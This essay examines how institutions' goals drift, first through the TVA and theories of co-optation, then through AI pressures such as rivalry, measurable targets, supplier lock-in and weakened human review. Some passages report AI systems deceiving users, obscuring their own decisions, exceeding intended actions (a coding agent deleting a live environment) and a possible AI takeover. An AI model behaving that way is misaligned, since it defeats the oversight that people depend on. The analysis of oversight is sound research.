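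Drift and conversion leave the formal rules untouched. Layering adds new rules to the old ones, so someone reading the statutes can see that something has changed, though perhaps not how much. Displacement is the easiest to see, at least once the new rules have replaced the old ones.

Hacker's scheme and Mahoney and Thelen's both predict which kind of change will occur, based on how hard it is to change the rules and how much freedom officials have in applying them. Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted their scheme from Hacker's, but the two make different predictions for every combination of these factors.

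| Changing the rules is | Officials' discretion is | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | low | drift | layering |
| hard | high | conversion | drift |
| easy | low | layering | displacement |
| easy | high | formal revision | conversion |

The difference arises partly because the works define drift differently. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement, which requires discretion, such as when a safety agency stops inspecting vigorously under a new president. Hacker mainly means rigid programmes that nobody updates. Mahoney and Thelen also assume that strong defenders of an institution can block new interpretations as well as new laws. Hacker treats laws and their interpretation separately, so opponents who can't change a law may still be able to change how officials apply it.

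Hacker's assumption fits the TVA better. Supporters of public land ownership lost the arguments inside the agency about how much land to buy, so their opponents did not have to amend the 1933 act.

### When a means becomes the end

An institution's goals can also change without outside influence. Sociologists use the term "goal displacement" for cases where people start to treat a means as if it were the purpose. The term is unrelated to the displacement of rules.

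Robert Michels described one version in *Political Parties* (1911), a study based largely on Germany's Social Democrats. A party that wants to transform society needs an organisation with full-time officials who can run meetings, manage money and negotiate. These officials become hard to replace. They also come to depend on the party for income and status, so they have more to lose if the government suppresses it. They grow cautious and avoid fights that might endanger the organisation, even though the party built it in order to fight. The party can keep its revolutionary programme while this happens.

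Robert Merton, who taught Selznick at Columbia, gave a different explanation in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for following rules. Over time, they come to value the rules for their own sake. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the staff apply the rules anyway. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew for the American explorer Richard Byrd in Antarctica. Officials refused him American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

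If Michels is right, an institution's goals should move towards whatever keeps its leaders safe. Merton's theory implies that the institution will keep doing what it did before, even where this no longer makes sense. Co-optation should instead produce new policies that match the preferences of a particular outside group. The TVA's land policy fits co-optation best, since neither habit nor a simple wish to survive explains why the agency came to oppose public ownership in particular. But Michels helps explain why its directors were willing to make concessions to win allies at all.

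### Four conditions to test

These cases suggest four conditions that make an institution's goals more likely to change when it absorbs an outside group. The conditions are inferences from a few histories, most of them American, and no study named here tests all four together.

An outside group has the most influence when it controls something that the institution needs and can't readily replace. A supplier or partner can win concessions because it might leave, much as the group in the earlier bargaining example won them because it might revolt. The TVA depended on the colleges' county agents, but it built its dams almost entirely with its own staff, despite strong opposition from construction companies that wanted the contracts. Researchers could test this condition by estimating how long an institution would take to replace each partner. If it concedes as much to partners it could replace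 in a month as to those that would take ten years to replace, the condition is wrong.

The second condition is that the group's influence goes unacknowledged. This matters because critics can challenge an open concession and voters can blame someone for it. Policy can still change without secrecy, since a government can openly write an ally's demands into law. But if acknowledgment does limit influence, concessions that appear in public agreements should be smaller or easier to reverse than those that don't. This will be hard to test, because researchers are more likely to find influence that has been acknowledged.

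Goals that are hard to measure should also change more easily. People could see whether a dam was finished and how much power it produced, and the TVA's chief accountant, Eric Kohler, designed a system that tracked the cost of each team's work. If the engineers had started to serve a partner's interests, costs would probably have risen or output fallen, and someone would have noticed. It was much harder to tell how well the agency was serving the valley's general welfare. Hacker makes a related comparison between public pensions, whose detailed formulas leave officials little room to change their purpose, and tax breaks for workplace benefits, which let employers pursue almost any aim, including keeping out unions. But a number is no protection if it measures the wrong thing, as Kerr's insurance company found when it used complaints to judge the accuracy of its payments.

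The last condition is that the people the original goal was meant to help are weak. Hacker contrasts American pensioners, who are well organised and fight cuts to Social Security, with poor families who received cash assistance and could not mount a united defence when Congress overhauled their programme in 1996. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* (O'Toole and Meier, 2004) statistically analysed the performance of 500 organisations over five years and found that outside partners can bias an organisation's work towards its more advantaged clients. This result makes it less likely that the TVA was a peculiar case, but an organisation can favour some clients over others without having changed its goals.

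When an institution's intended beneficiaries have organised allies, those allies can help change what it does in the beneficiaries' favour, as a case in Mahoney and Thelen shows. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a commission on equal employment, but the compromise needed to pass it left the commission with very little power. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

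The TVA case can't show which of the four conditions matters most. Its farm programme met all of them to some degree and its dam programme met few or none, so any one of them might explain the difference. A better test would use an institution with dozens of programmes, some of them run with outside partners. Researchers would score each programme on the four conditions before looking at how its spending and decisions had changed over ten years. They would have to include programmes that did not change. Selznick's book became famous because the TVA did change, and a theory built only from such cases will make co-optation look more dangerous than it is.

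### When the outsiders change instead

Absorbing pressure often works as the institution intended. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) builds on Selznick's work to describe co-optation as leaders inviting others to share power while keeping it for themselves. The invitation makes the leaders look legitimate, and those who accept lose some of their freedom to oppose the leaders. On this view, the main danger of co-optation is that the institution doesn't change.

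Both outcomes occurred at the TVA. It gave way on land but kept control of its dams, and during the war it finished the huge Douglas Dam in just over a year, after overcoming opposition from Tennessee's senior senator. If the farm lobby's support helped it do this, the agency saved one goal by giving up part of another. Selznick seems to have accepted that some such bargains are worth making. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick 2015), a talk given fifty years after his book appeared and later reprinted in a collection, he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals.

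When a former critic joins an institution's advisory board and stops complaining, it can be hard to tell whether the institution has silenced the critic or adopted the critic's policy, because the complaints would stop in either case. An observer would have to record what each side wanted before the arrangement began, then check later whether the critic, the institution or, as sometimes happens, both had changed position.

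An institution that neutralises its partners may also harm itself. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on research by the political scientist Dan Slater, discuss Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades. Suharto kept power by building coalitions and balancing the organisations he had co-opted against one another, so that none could challenge him. But this also weakened those organisations' independent ability to use force, which Slater argues contributed to the regime's collapse.

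## How could pressure from AI change an institution's goals?

The TVA changed its land policy because it needed county agents and allies in Congress. An institution under pressure from AI may instead need to keep up with its rivals, hit the targets its software optimizes for, keep a supplier's system running, or avoid the expense of going back to its old way of working. Each of these needs could change the institution's goals or make a change last. In each case, the pressure would change goals through several steps, at least one of which has little evidence behind it.

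### Rivals make refusal costly

An organisation that refuses AI can lose ground without getting any worse at its job. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a formal economic model of reliance on AI, captures this with the payoff

*u* = *y* − *χ* × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*),

where *y* is one competitor's output, *ȳ* is the average output, and *χ* is the penalty for each unit by which the competitor falls below that average.

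In an invented example, everyone produces 80 without AI. Adopting it raises output to 100 but causes later losses worth 25, perhaps because staff forget how to do the work, so adopting is worth 75. While nobody else adopts, refusing is better because it is worth 80. Once everyone else has adopted, average output is 100. With *χ* at 0.5, a holdout loses half of its 20-point shortfall, so refusing is worth only 80 − 0.5 × 20 = 70. The last holdout therefore adopts too, and everyone ends up with 75 instead of 80.

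Adopting AI can change an institution's goals, but only through further steps. A leader who fears falling behind tells staff to move quickly. Testing, legal review and consultation slow them down, so they start to treat these checks as obstacles. If a check protected one of the institution's purposes, that purpose gets weaker.

The early steps are visible at the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo to commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). The memo (Department of War, 2026) requires the leaders of the department's main AI projects to demonstrate progress every month. It also gave every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow soon after. According to Air University's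 *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", and that the speed of AI deployment will become a benchmark for its programmes.

Hegseth's choice of speed is not a goal shift, because he made it openly and had the authority to make it. A goal shift could follow if testing offices, under pressure to avoid delay, gradually stopped failing unsafe systems while still formally required to test them. The memo makes this easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that it has happened.

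The first step is doubtful because an institution may lose little by refusing AI. In the example above, the holdout gives in only if *χ* is greater than 0.25. An army may well believe that its penalty is far higher, but a benefits agency has no competitor for its claimants and may only have to worry about a finance ministry that compares it with other agencies. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) found that organisations limited or rejected AI where it challenged their mission or their control over data, though their staff used it to summarise meetings and help with reports to donors. Organisations like these may be unusually willing to accept losses for their principles, and their funders could become less patient.

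### Countable work crowds out the rest

Once an institution has adopted AI, the software tends to take over work that leaves a record. Developers need recorded outcomes to train and test a system, and managers need them to judge whether it is worth its price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the wider pattern "measurability-biased technical change". Automation makes measurable work cheap, while checking whether the work was any good still takes human attention. A benefits office can count its closed files in seconds, but a caseworker may need an afternoon to find out whether one refused claimant was entitled to money.

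Suppose the office starts closing files faster. Its director reports the improvement, and the ministry, which sees the figure in every budget round, asks for a higher one. Managers move staff to meet the new target. Work that nobody records, such as talking a confused claimant through a form, gets whatever time is left. The insurance clerks Kerr described behaved much like this without any software. AI increases the pressure because it makes recorded work so much quicker than unrecorded work.

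American welfare offices provide some evidence that pressure from AI can change an institution's goals. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, traced six state and county systems over time to see whether each one mainly supported people or mainly policed them. Agencies could easily publicise money saved and violations found, but prevented crises are hard to cite in a budget request. New York's labour department announced that it had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. It couldn't substantiate the figure when state auditors asked, and it refused to give them the data they needed to assess it themselves.

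But neglected work can often be measured if someone pays for it. Los Angeles County runs a programme that predicts who is likely to become homeless and offers them help. An affiliated research lab measures whether the help works, and Dedyaev found no shift towards policing people in four years. AI could also make more kinds of work measurable, since a language model can read thousands of case notes and estimate how many callers got a useful answer. The mechanism therefore depends on an institution measuring one thing and not the other. Dedyaev's study can't show how common that is, because it covers six systems, one researcher did all the coding, and the surviving documents are most plentiful where people had already complained or sued.

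### Suppliers and in-house advocates gain a say

Many public agencies lack the experts to build AI systems and see buying them as the only option, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026). Agencies buy these systems under rules written for goods and basic services. Some AI features are never reviewed because agencies get them through a small purchase, a subscription or a donation.

The supplier then makes policy choices. Suppose a fraud detector sends the riskiest claims to investigators. Whether it flags 5 percent or 15 percent of claims affects how many honest people wait longer for their money. A legislature could reasonably want to debate the percentage, but it may be a default setting that nobody at the agency has thought to change.

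Influence can also grow inside the agency. Its data unit learns to run the system, and other departments come to rely on the unit. Perrow argued that the group handling an organisation's most critical task gains power over its goals. The unit head's budget and reputation now depend on the system, so they have good reason to speak up for it in meetings the supplier doesn't attend. When the agency plans its next few years, the supplier and the data unit will both tend to recommend aims that the system can serve.

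A supplier can also narrow an institution's choices by refusing to allow some uses of its AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a company's usage policies, updates or withdrawal of service could change what an armed force is able to decide. A public dispute over military uses of AI prompted the paper. The dispute involved Anthropic, an AI company with a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Because the dispute was public, officials could contest the company's influence, unlike the unacknowledged influence that Selznick worried about.

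A supplier has more influence over an institution when it is harder to replace, and the evidence on how hard AI suppliers are to replace is mixed. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that packaged business software is becoming harder to leave as vendors add AI features. But organisations that write their own software with AI's help keep their code, and can switch fairly cheaply between several companies that offer comparable models. In Dedyaev's six cases, the type of developer didn't predict the outcome. Michigan used a contractor and New York's labour department built its system itself, yet both moved towards policing claimants. Six cases are too few to rule out that suppliers matter, but New York's shows that an institution can change in this way without an outside developer.

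### Going back becomes too expensive

An organisation keeps adapting to a system long after it has installed it. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how this happens: managers redesign dashboards around the model's outputs, cut staff and let the procedures for exceptional cases decay, while other software comes to expect machine-generated inputs. They represent the build-up with a path-dependence equation:

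*m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*).

Here *m* is how well the rest of the organisation fits a particular way of doing the work. The share of tasks done that way in period *t* is *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, and *δ* sets how much fit each period of use adds. In their model, tasks flow towards whichever option has the higher utility,

*U* = *q*/*c* + *ηm*,

where *q* is quality, *c* is cost and *η* is the weight given to fit. An option can therefore stay ahead because the organisation has arranged itself around it, even if something else would do the work better for the money.

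Suppose an agency gives 80 percent of its claims to software and 20 percent to caseworkers. Both offer the same quality for their cost, so *q*/*c* is 1 for each. Both start with a fit of 0, *δ* is 0.1 and *η* is 1. Each quarter the software's fit rises by 0.08 and the caseworkers' by 0.02. After ten quarters the software's utility is 1.8 and the caseworkers' is 1.2. To be preferred, the caseworkers would now have to offer over 60 percent more quality for the money, when at the start slightly more would have been enough. This example holds the shares fixed, but in the full model the software's growing lead would attract more tasks and the gap would widen faster.

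The equation has an odd feature, which is that nothing ever wears off. The caseworkers' fit would stay at 0.2 even after the last of them had retired. In a real office, people leave and skills fade, and that is a large part of why going back costs so much. Adding a decay rate *d* would deal with this:

*m*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*)*m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*).

If *d* is 0.1 and the shares stay the same, the software's advantage in fit never exceeds 0.6, whereas in the original equation it grows without limit. If the agency took all its tasks away from the software, the software's fit would halve in under seven quarters. With decay, unused skills disappear, but once an agency starts taking tasks back from the software, doing so gets easier. Shu and Wei acknowledge that their model still needs calibrating against real sectors, so nobody knows which version is more accurate.

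The best-documented case of attempted reversal in Dedyaev's study involves MiDAS, Michigan's software that wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. A single administrative decision started the automated accusations, whereas Dedyaev says reversing them took nine years and a $20 million settlement. This probably overstates how hard it was to stop the software. In Dedyaev's own timeline, the automated accusations ran from 2013 to 2015, so much of the nine years went on court cases and compensation. Klarna's chief executive changed course on AI customer service without a court order.

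When a system becomes hard to remove, whatever it is doing at the time becomes hard to change, and that could be something good. Washington State's legislature, for example, wrote a supportive aim into law for a programme that helps young people leaving foster care, which made the aim harder to abandon. Difficulty of removal matters to goal shifts mainly because it can make temporary changes permanent, though it doesn't give an institution new goals by itself.

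### Two routes that these mechanisms miss

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats governance as a loop in which people send demands to institutions, institutions turn them into decisions, and the public responds to the results. It describes seven ways AI could break this loop.

Several of these are already covered or concern something else. Normative centralisation, where a government buys a model along with its developer's rules about acceptable answers, is a form of supplier influence. Unauditable authority means nobody can reconstruct why an AI system decided as it did, which makes a goal shift harder to correct but doesn't cause one. Power concentration concerns whole societies. Epistemic flood and belief reinforcement mainly affect what the public believes, and affect institutions only indirectly.

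AI can change even an agency that doesn't use it, by congesting the agency with appeals and comments. Writing an appeal or commenting on a proposed rule used to take effort, which kept the numbers manageable. AI removes most of that effort. An agency that must by law answer everyone may respond with more complicated forms or a paid fast lane. People with little time or money then give up, and the agency ends up working mostly for those who can get past these barriers.

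Floods of requests have diverted institutions from their main work even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. This did not lastingly change the county's goals. Agencies also have better ways to respond than raising barriers to public input. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest online platforms where people vote on statements, or panels of randomly chosen citizens, both of which are harder to flood.

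AI could also change an institution's goals by shaping what its leaders see. Belief homogenisation narrows public debate when many people rely on similar models, and the same could happen in a minister's office. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes AI systems that rank documents, summarise evidence and draft recommendations for decision-makers, and compares them to the ministers of imperial China. The emperor had the final say but could not observe a huge territory or read every report, so power shifted towards the people who prepared matters for his decision. Likewise, a minister may choose freely among three options drafted by AI and never learn that there was a fourth.

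An institution's goals could shift this way even if no rival, target or supplier pushes it to change. So far, the evidence is about individuals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved their own stated views towards the model's. Ministries have rival advisers and officials who point out what a briefing has left out, so the effect on a whole institution could be smaller.

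### Is this co-optation?

Suppliers and in-house advocates fit Selznick's account quite well. A supplier wants its contract renewed and can disrupt an agency's work by leaving. The head of a data unit wants a bigger budget. An agency that depends on them may adjust its policies to keep them happy, as the TVA did for the land-grant colleges, and it has the same reason the TVA had to keep quiet about doing so.

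The earlier bargaining example doesn't fit a program that sorts benefit claims. In that example, the rival group had influence because it threatened to revolt. The program makes no threats, need not prefer one policy to another, and gains nothing when the agency gives way.

Goal displacement, where a means becomes the purpose, better describes an agency that closes files because closing them has become easy. Drift fits other cases better. Suppose a law sets the number of staff who hear appeals, and AI-written appeals triple their workload. The rules haven't changed, but each appeal gets a third of the attention it used to.

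One way to tell these apart would be to see what happens when the agency changes supplier. If it has been co-opted, a new supplier with different interests should bring different policies. If closed files have displaced the original goal, a new supplier will make little difference while closed files remain the target. Under drift, changing the supplier or the target won't help, because the law itself is out of date. The remedies also differ, since removing a supplier from an agency's planning board does very little if the problem was the target. Dedyaev's finding that outcomes didn't vary with the type of developer is weak evidence of displacement.

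More capable systems could blur the distinction. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites records of AI systems that disregarded instructions and deceived their users. If a system consistently pursued an aim of its own and could trade favours to advance it, Selznick's account would apply to it directly. The institution would then also face a more serious problem, much closer to an AI takeover.

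### A benefits agency from 2027 to 2029

In an invented example of how the mechanisms might combine, a national agency that pays disability benefits has 1,000 caseworkers at the start of 2027. They spend 40 percent of their hours helping claimants by explaining forms, tracking down missing medical records and visiting people who can't travel. That share then falls by two percentage points a quarter, reaching 20 percent after ten quarters, while an official continues to sign every decision.

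| Date | What the agency does | Hours spent helping | What could have stopped the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Buys AI software to clear a backlog | 40% | Paying claimants while they appeal, so that wrongful refusals cost the agency money |
| July 2027 | Makes cases closed its main target | 36% | A second target for the share of entitled people who get paid |
| January 2028 | Cuts caseworkers from 1,000 to 750 | 32% | Keeping enough staff to work without the software |
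| October 2028 | Gives its supplier a seat on the planning board | 26% | Limiting the supplier to technical advice |
| April 2029 | Rewrites guidance around what the system can measure | 22% | A review of the guidance against the agency's founding law |

The first decision, to use the software, is a good one, because people have been waiting seven months for money and the software reads applications and drafts decisions much faster than staff can. In July the ministry asks for evidence of progress. The system already counts closed cases, so the director makes the number of closed cases the main target, reasonably expecting that faster closure will mean faster payment. But a caseworker can close an incomplete application in minutes by refusing it, while helping the claimant complete it takes an hour.

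By January 2028 the finance ministry wants the savings it was promised. The agency offers voluntary redundancy, and many of its most experienced caseworkers take it. Soon the supplier's engineers understand the claims process better than anyone left at the agency, so giving the supplier a seat on the planning board seems sensible. The supplier proposes extending the software to requests for home visits. Finally, the agency rewrites its guidance to have staff record their work under the software's categories. None of these covers helping someone with a form, so caseworkers who still do it appear idle.

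The share of caseworkers' time spent on help halves, but the total time falls further because there are also fewer caseworkers. At the start, 1,000 caseworkers spent 40 percent of their time on help, equivalent to 400 people working on it full time. By July 2029, 750 caseworkers spend 20 percent, equivalent to 150 people, a fall of more than 60 percent.

Whether this counts as a goal shift depends partly on what the director knew. If she expected the target to increase wrongful refusals and accepted that, someone with authority chose the new goal. If she thought closed cases measured how quickly people were being paid, nobody chose it. The 2029 guidance raises the same question. AI also may not have been responsible, since a backlog and a tight budget could have produced the same target in an agency with no software. The best evidence on this point would come from a similar agency that faced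 the same cuts without adopting AI.

The fall could also be harmless. If the software fills in forms from tax and medical records, fewer people will need help with them. To check, the agency could have independent caseworkers re-examine a random sample of refusals. If wrongful refusals hadn't become more common, and people who needed help weren't giving up before they applied, the fall in hours would be a genuine saving.

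The shift is easiest to stop early. Dedyaev found several features of the Los Angeles programme that seem to have prevented drift. It had no way to penalise people, so the state bore the consequences of mistakes. Staff exercised their own judgment, and the model's output did not have the status of a decision. No law tied anyone's rights to the model, and outsiders kept evaluating it. The invented agency can't copy all of this, because refusing some claims is part of its job, but it could make its errors cost it money by paying people while they appeal. January 2028 is probably its last easy chance to change course, because after the redundancies it would first have to hire and train new caseworkers.

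An audit might not be enough to change a system. New York's auditors strongly criticised the labour department's fraud system but had no power to force a change, and the system stayed in place. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect went through nine years of outside evaluation, press investigation and federal scrutiny without changing in any of the features that Dedyaev coded.

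*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises stories about gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the people who would resist. This scenario is open to the same criticism. A union might strike over the 250 lost posts, claimants might sue, or a newspaper might report that the agency refused a dying man's claim over a missing page. If each of the five steps independently had an 80 percent chance of happening, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The steps aren't independent, because an agency that has lost its experienced staff is more likely to rely on its supplier. Still, the criticism is fair, and a long chain of plausible steps can easily seem more likely than it is.

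### A defence supply chain in six months

Bollinger and colleagues describe a faster hypothetical case. A defence ministry contracts with an AI vendor for a system that manages military supplies, with access to the ministry's inventory, procurement, transport and budget systems. Under economic and geopolitical pressure, the ministry deploys it with little adversarial testing. The system pursues efficiency metrics aggressively, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments, and starts to make purchases that depart from what commanders intended. When officials ask about its decisions, its explanations satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding by itself.

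Over six months the supply chain comes to depend on these choices, so overriding the system would disrupt operations. When a real supply disruption occurs, the ministry discovers during combat that critical forward positions don't have enough supplies, and it can't reverse the arrangements quickly.

Rivalry, measurable targets and the growing difficulty of reversal all appear in the defence case, but co-optation has almost no part in it because the supplier does nothing after winning the contract. The system also makes many of the decisions itself, whereas in the benefits agency AI changed what was easy and what was visible, and people made the decisions that moved the agency away from its purpose. Six months is a short time for an institution's goals to change. If the ministry removed the system as soon as it understood the problem, this would be a failure of oversight. It would look more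 like a goal shift if officials noticed the departures from command intent and kept adapting to them because overriding the system had become too disruptive.

Bollinger and colleagues say the scenario requires only capabilities that AI systems already have. One of their examples is from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, responded to a routine bug by deleting and rebuilding the whole live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The incident shows that an authorised system can do far more than its operators intended. But an outage is immediately obvious, so the incident doesn't show that such a system could go wrong for six months without anyone stopping it.

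Those six quiet months are the hardest part of the defence story to believe, because soldiers at a forward position know how much fuel and ammunition they have and can complain to their chain of command. A disabled person who gives up halfway through a benefits form may never complain. The benefits agency changes more slowly than the defence ministry, but the change may be more likely to go unnoticed.

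## Can people keep approving decisions without steering them?

An official at the invented benefits agency signed every decision from 2027 to 2029, but the agency's purpose changed anyway. Signing gives officials formal control, but they have effective control only if they would notice a bad recommendation and could do something about it. They can lose effective control because software determines which options they see, because they have no time to check, or because they no longer have the skill or independent information needed to disagree.

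### Choosing among options that software prepared

Someone who picks one of three drafts can steer only as far as the drafts differ. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often face this kind of choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the agent stopped work without being interrupted, 35 percent of the time it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. That figure doesn't measure how often the proposals left out a better approach.

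Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is somewhat reassuring. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made on average about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, so they mostly still set their own aims. These two kinds of decision are harder to separate in a public agency, where a technical setting such as a fraud detector's threshold can amount to a policy choice.

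Breast screening offers more direct evidence of what happens when software leaves something out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included unusually many AI errors. Still, the readers had the full images both times, whereas a minister given an AI summary doesn't have the papers it omits.

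Some people also hand over choices they could easily make themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of conversations about software. Some users kept asking what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged.

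In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. The users were private individuals, not officials, and they may really have wanted to defer. But an institution that judges its AI tools by how much staff like them could miss the same problem.

### Too little time to check

The American health insurer Cigna had its doctors quickly approve claim denials produced with software much simpler than today's AI. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses it was approved for. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former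 Cigna doctor said.

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to internal records. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared these cases, and it estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal.

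Cigna (2023) replied that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that it covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it pays most of these claims automatically, that the denials make up less than 1 percent of its total claims, and that most patients face no extra cost. On a separate page, Cigna called a recent media story "riddled with factual errors". A class action filed that July alleged that the company had broken California's rules on fair and thorough reviews, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

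Cigna's reply suggests that patients may have been harmed less than one would expect from the number of denials, but it doesn't explain what a doctor can judge in 1.2 seconds. The case shows that a company can keep a legally required sign-off while removing nearly all the judgment from it. It is not a goal shift, because executives designed the system to save money and, according to a former official, the legal department cleared it.

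AI agents create a similar problem by asking for permission many times a day. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company tested what people do when one isn't. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

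Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer would. But their stakes stayed the same throughout, so habit or fatigue more likely explains why they got worse as sessions went on, although the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

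Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. Plans give people more to disagree with, so attention may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests that an institution could get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, larger questions.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude from 14 expert interviews that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. People review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up. The most detailed account comes from a software engineer, who expected cases where "humans allowed them to do that because they got lazy". Interviews like these can suggest that a pattern exists but can't establish how common it is.

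Checking fewer recommendations may be a reasonable decision rather than laziness. If each check takes five minutes and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, it takes a reviewer who catches every error about 83 hours of checking to find each one. Many sensible managers would cut back. This becomes a problem if the error rate rises after people have stopped checking.

### Losing the means to disagree

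Having time to check isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the original recommendations. The other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

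Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. The second group still received correct recommendations in three of the six cases, so the harm in the other three was probably greater than the average difference. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

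As Sánchez notes, the trial shows only that these doctors remained vulnerable after training. It had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The weakness may therefore have more to do with how people take advice than with AI.

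Experience offers some protection against following wrong suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, and no patient depended on the answers. But the difference between the groups suggests that an office might catch fewer of an AI's mistakes after its senior staff take voluntary redundancy.

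People who stay in their jobs may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so different patients or the time of year could explain the fall. Patients may still benefit overall, since AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in a randomised trial. But a doctor who misses more growths without AI is also less able to notice when the AI misses one.

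Even a skilled reviewer cannot see some errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot calculate those figures. Cigna's doctors had even less information if, as former employees said, they never saw the patient's records.

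### Do experienced users supervise better?

A more optimistic explanation for why people approve so much is that they may have found a better way to supervise than checking each step. The Anthropic study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's researchers think these users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

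The interruptions are only moderate evidence for this. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 percent happened because users changed what they wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The researchers didn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

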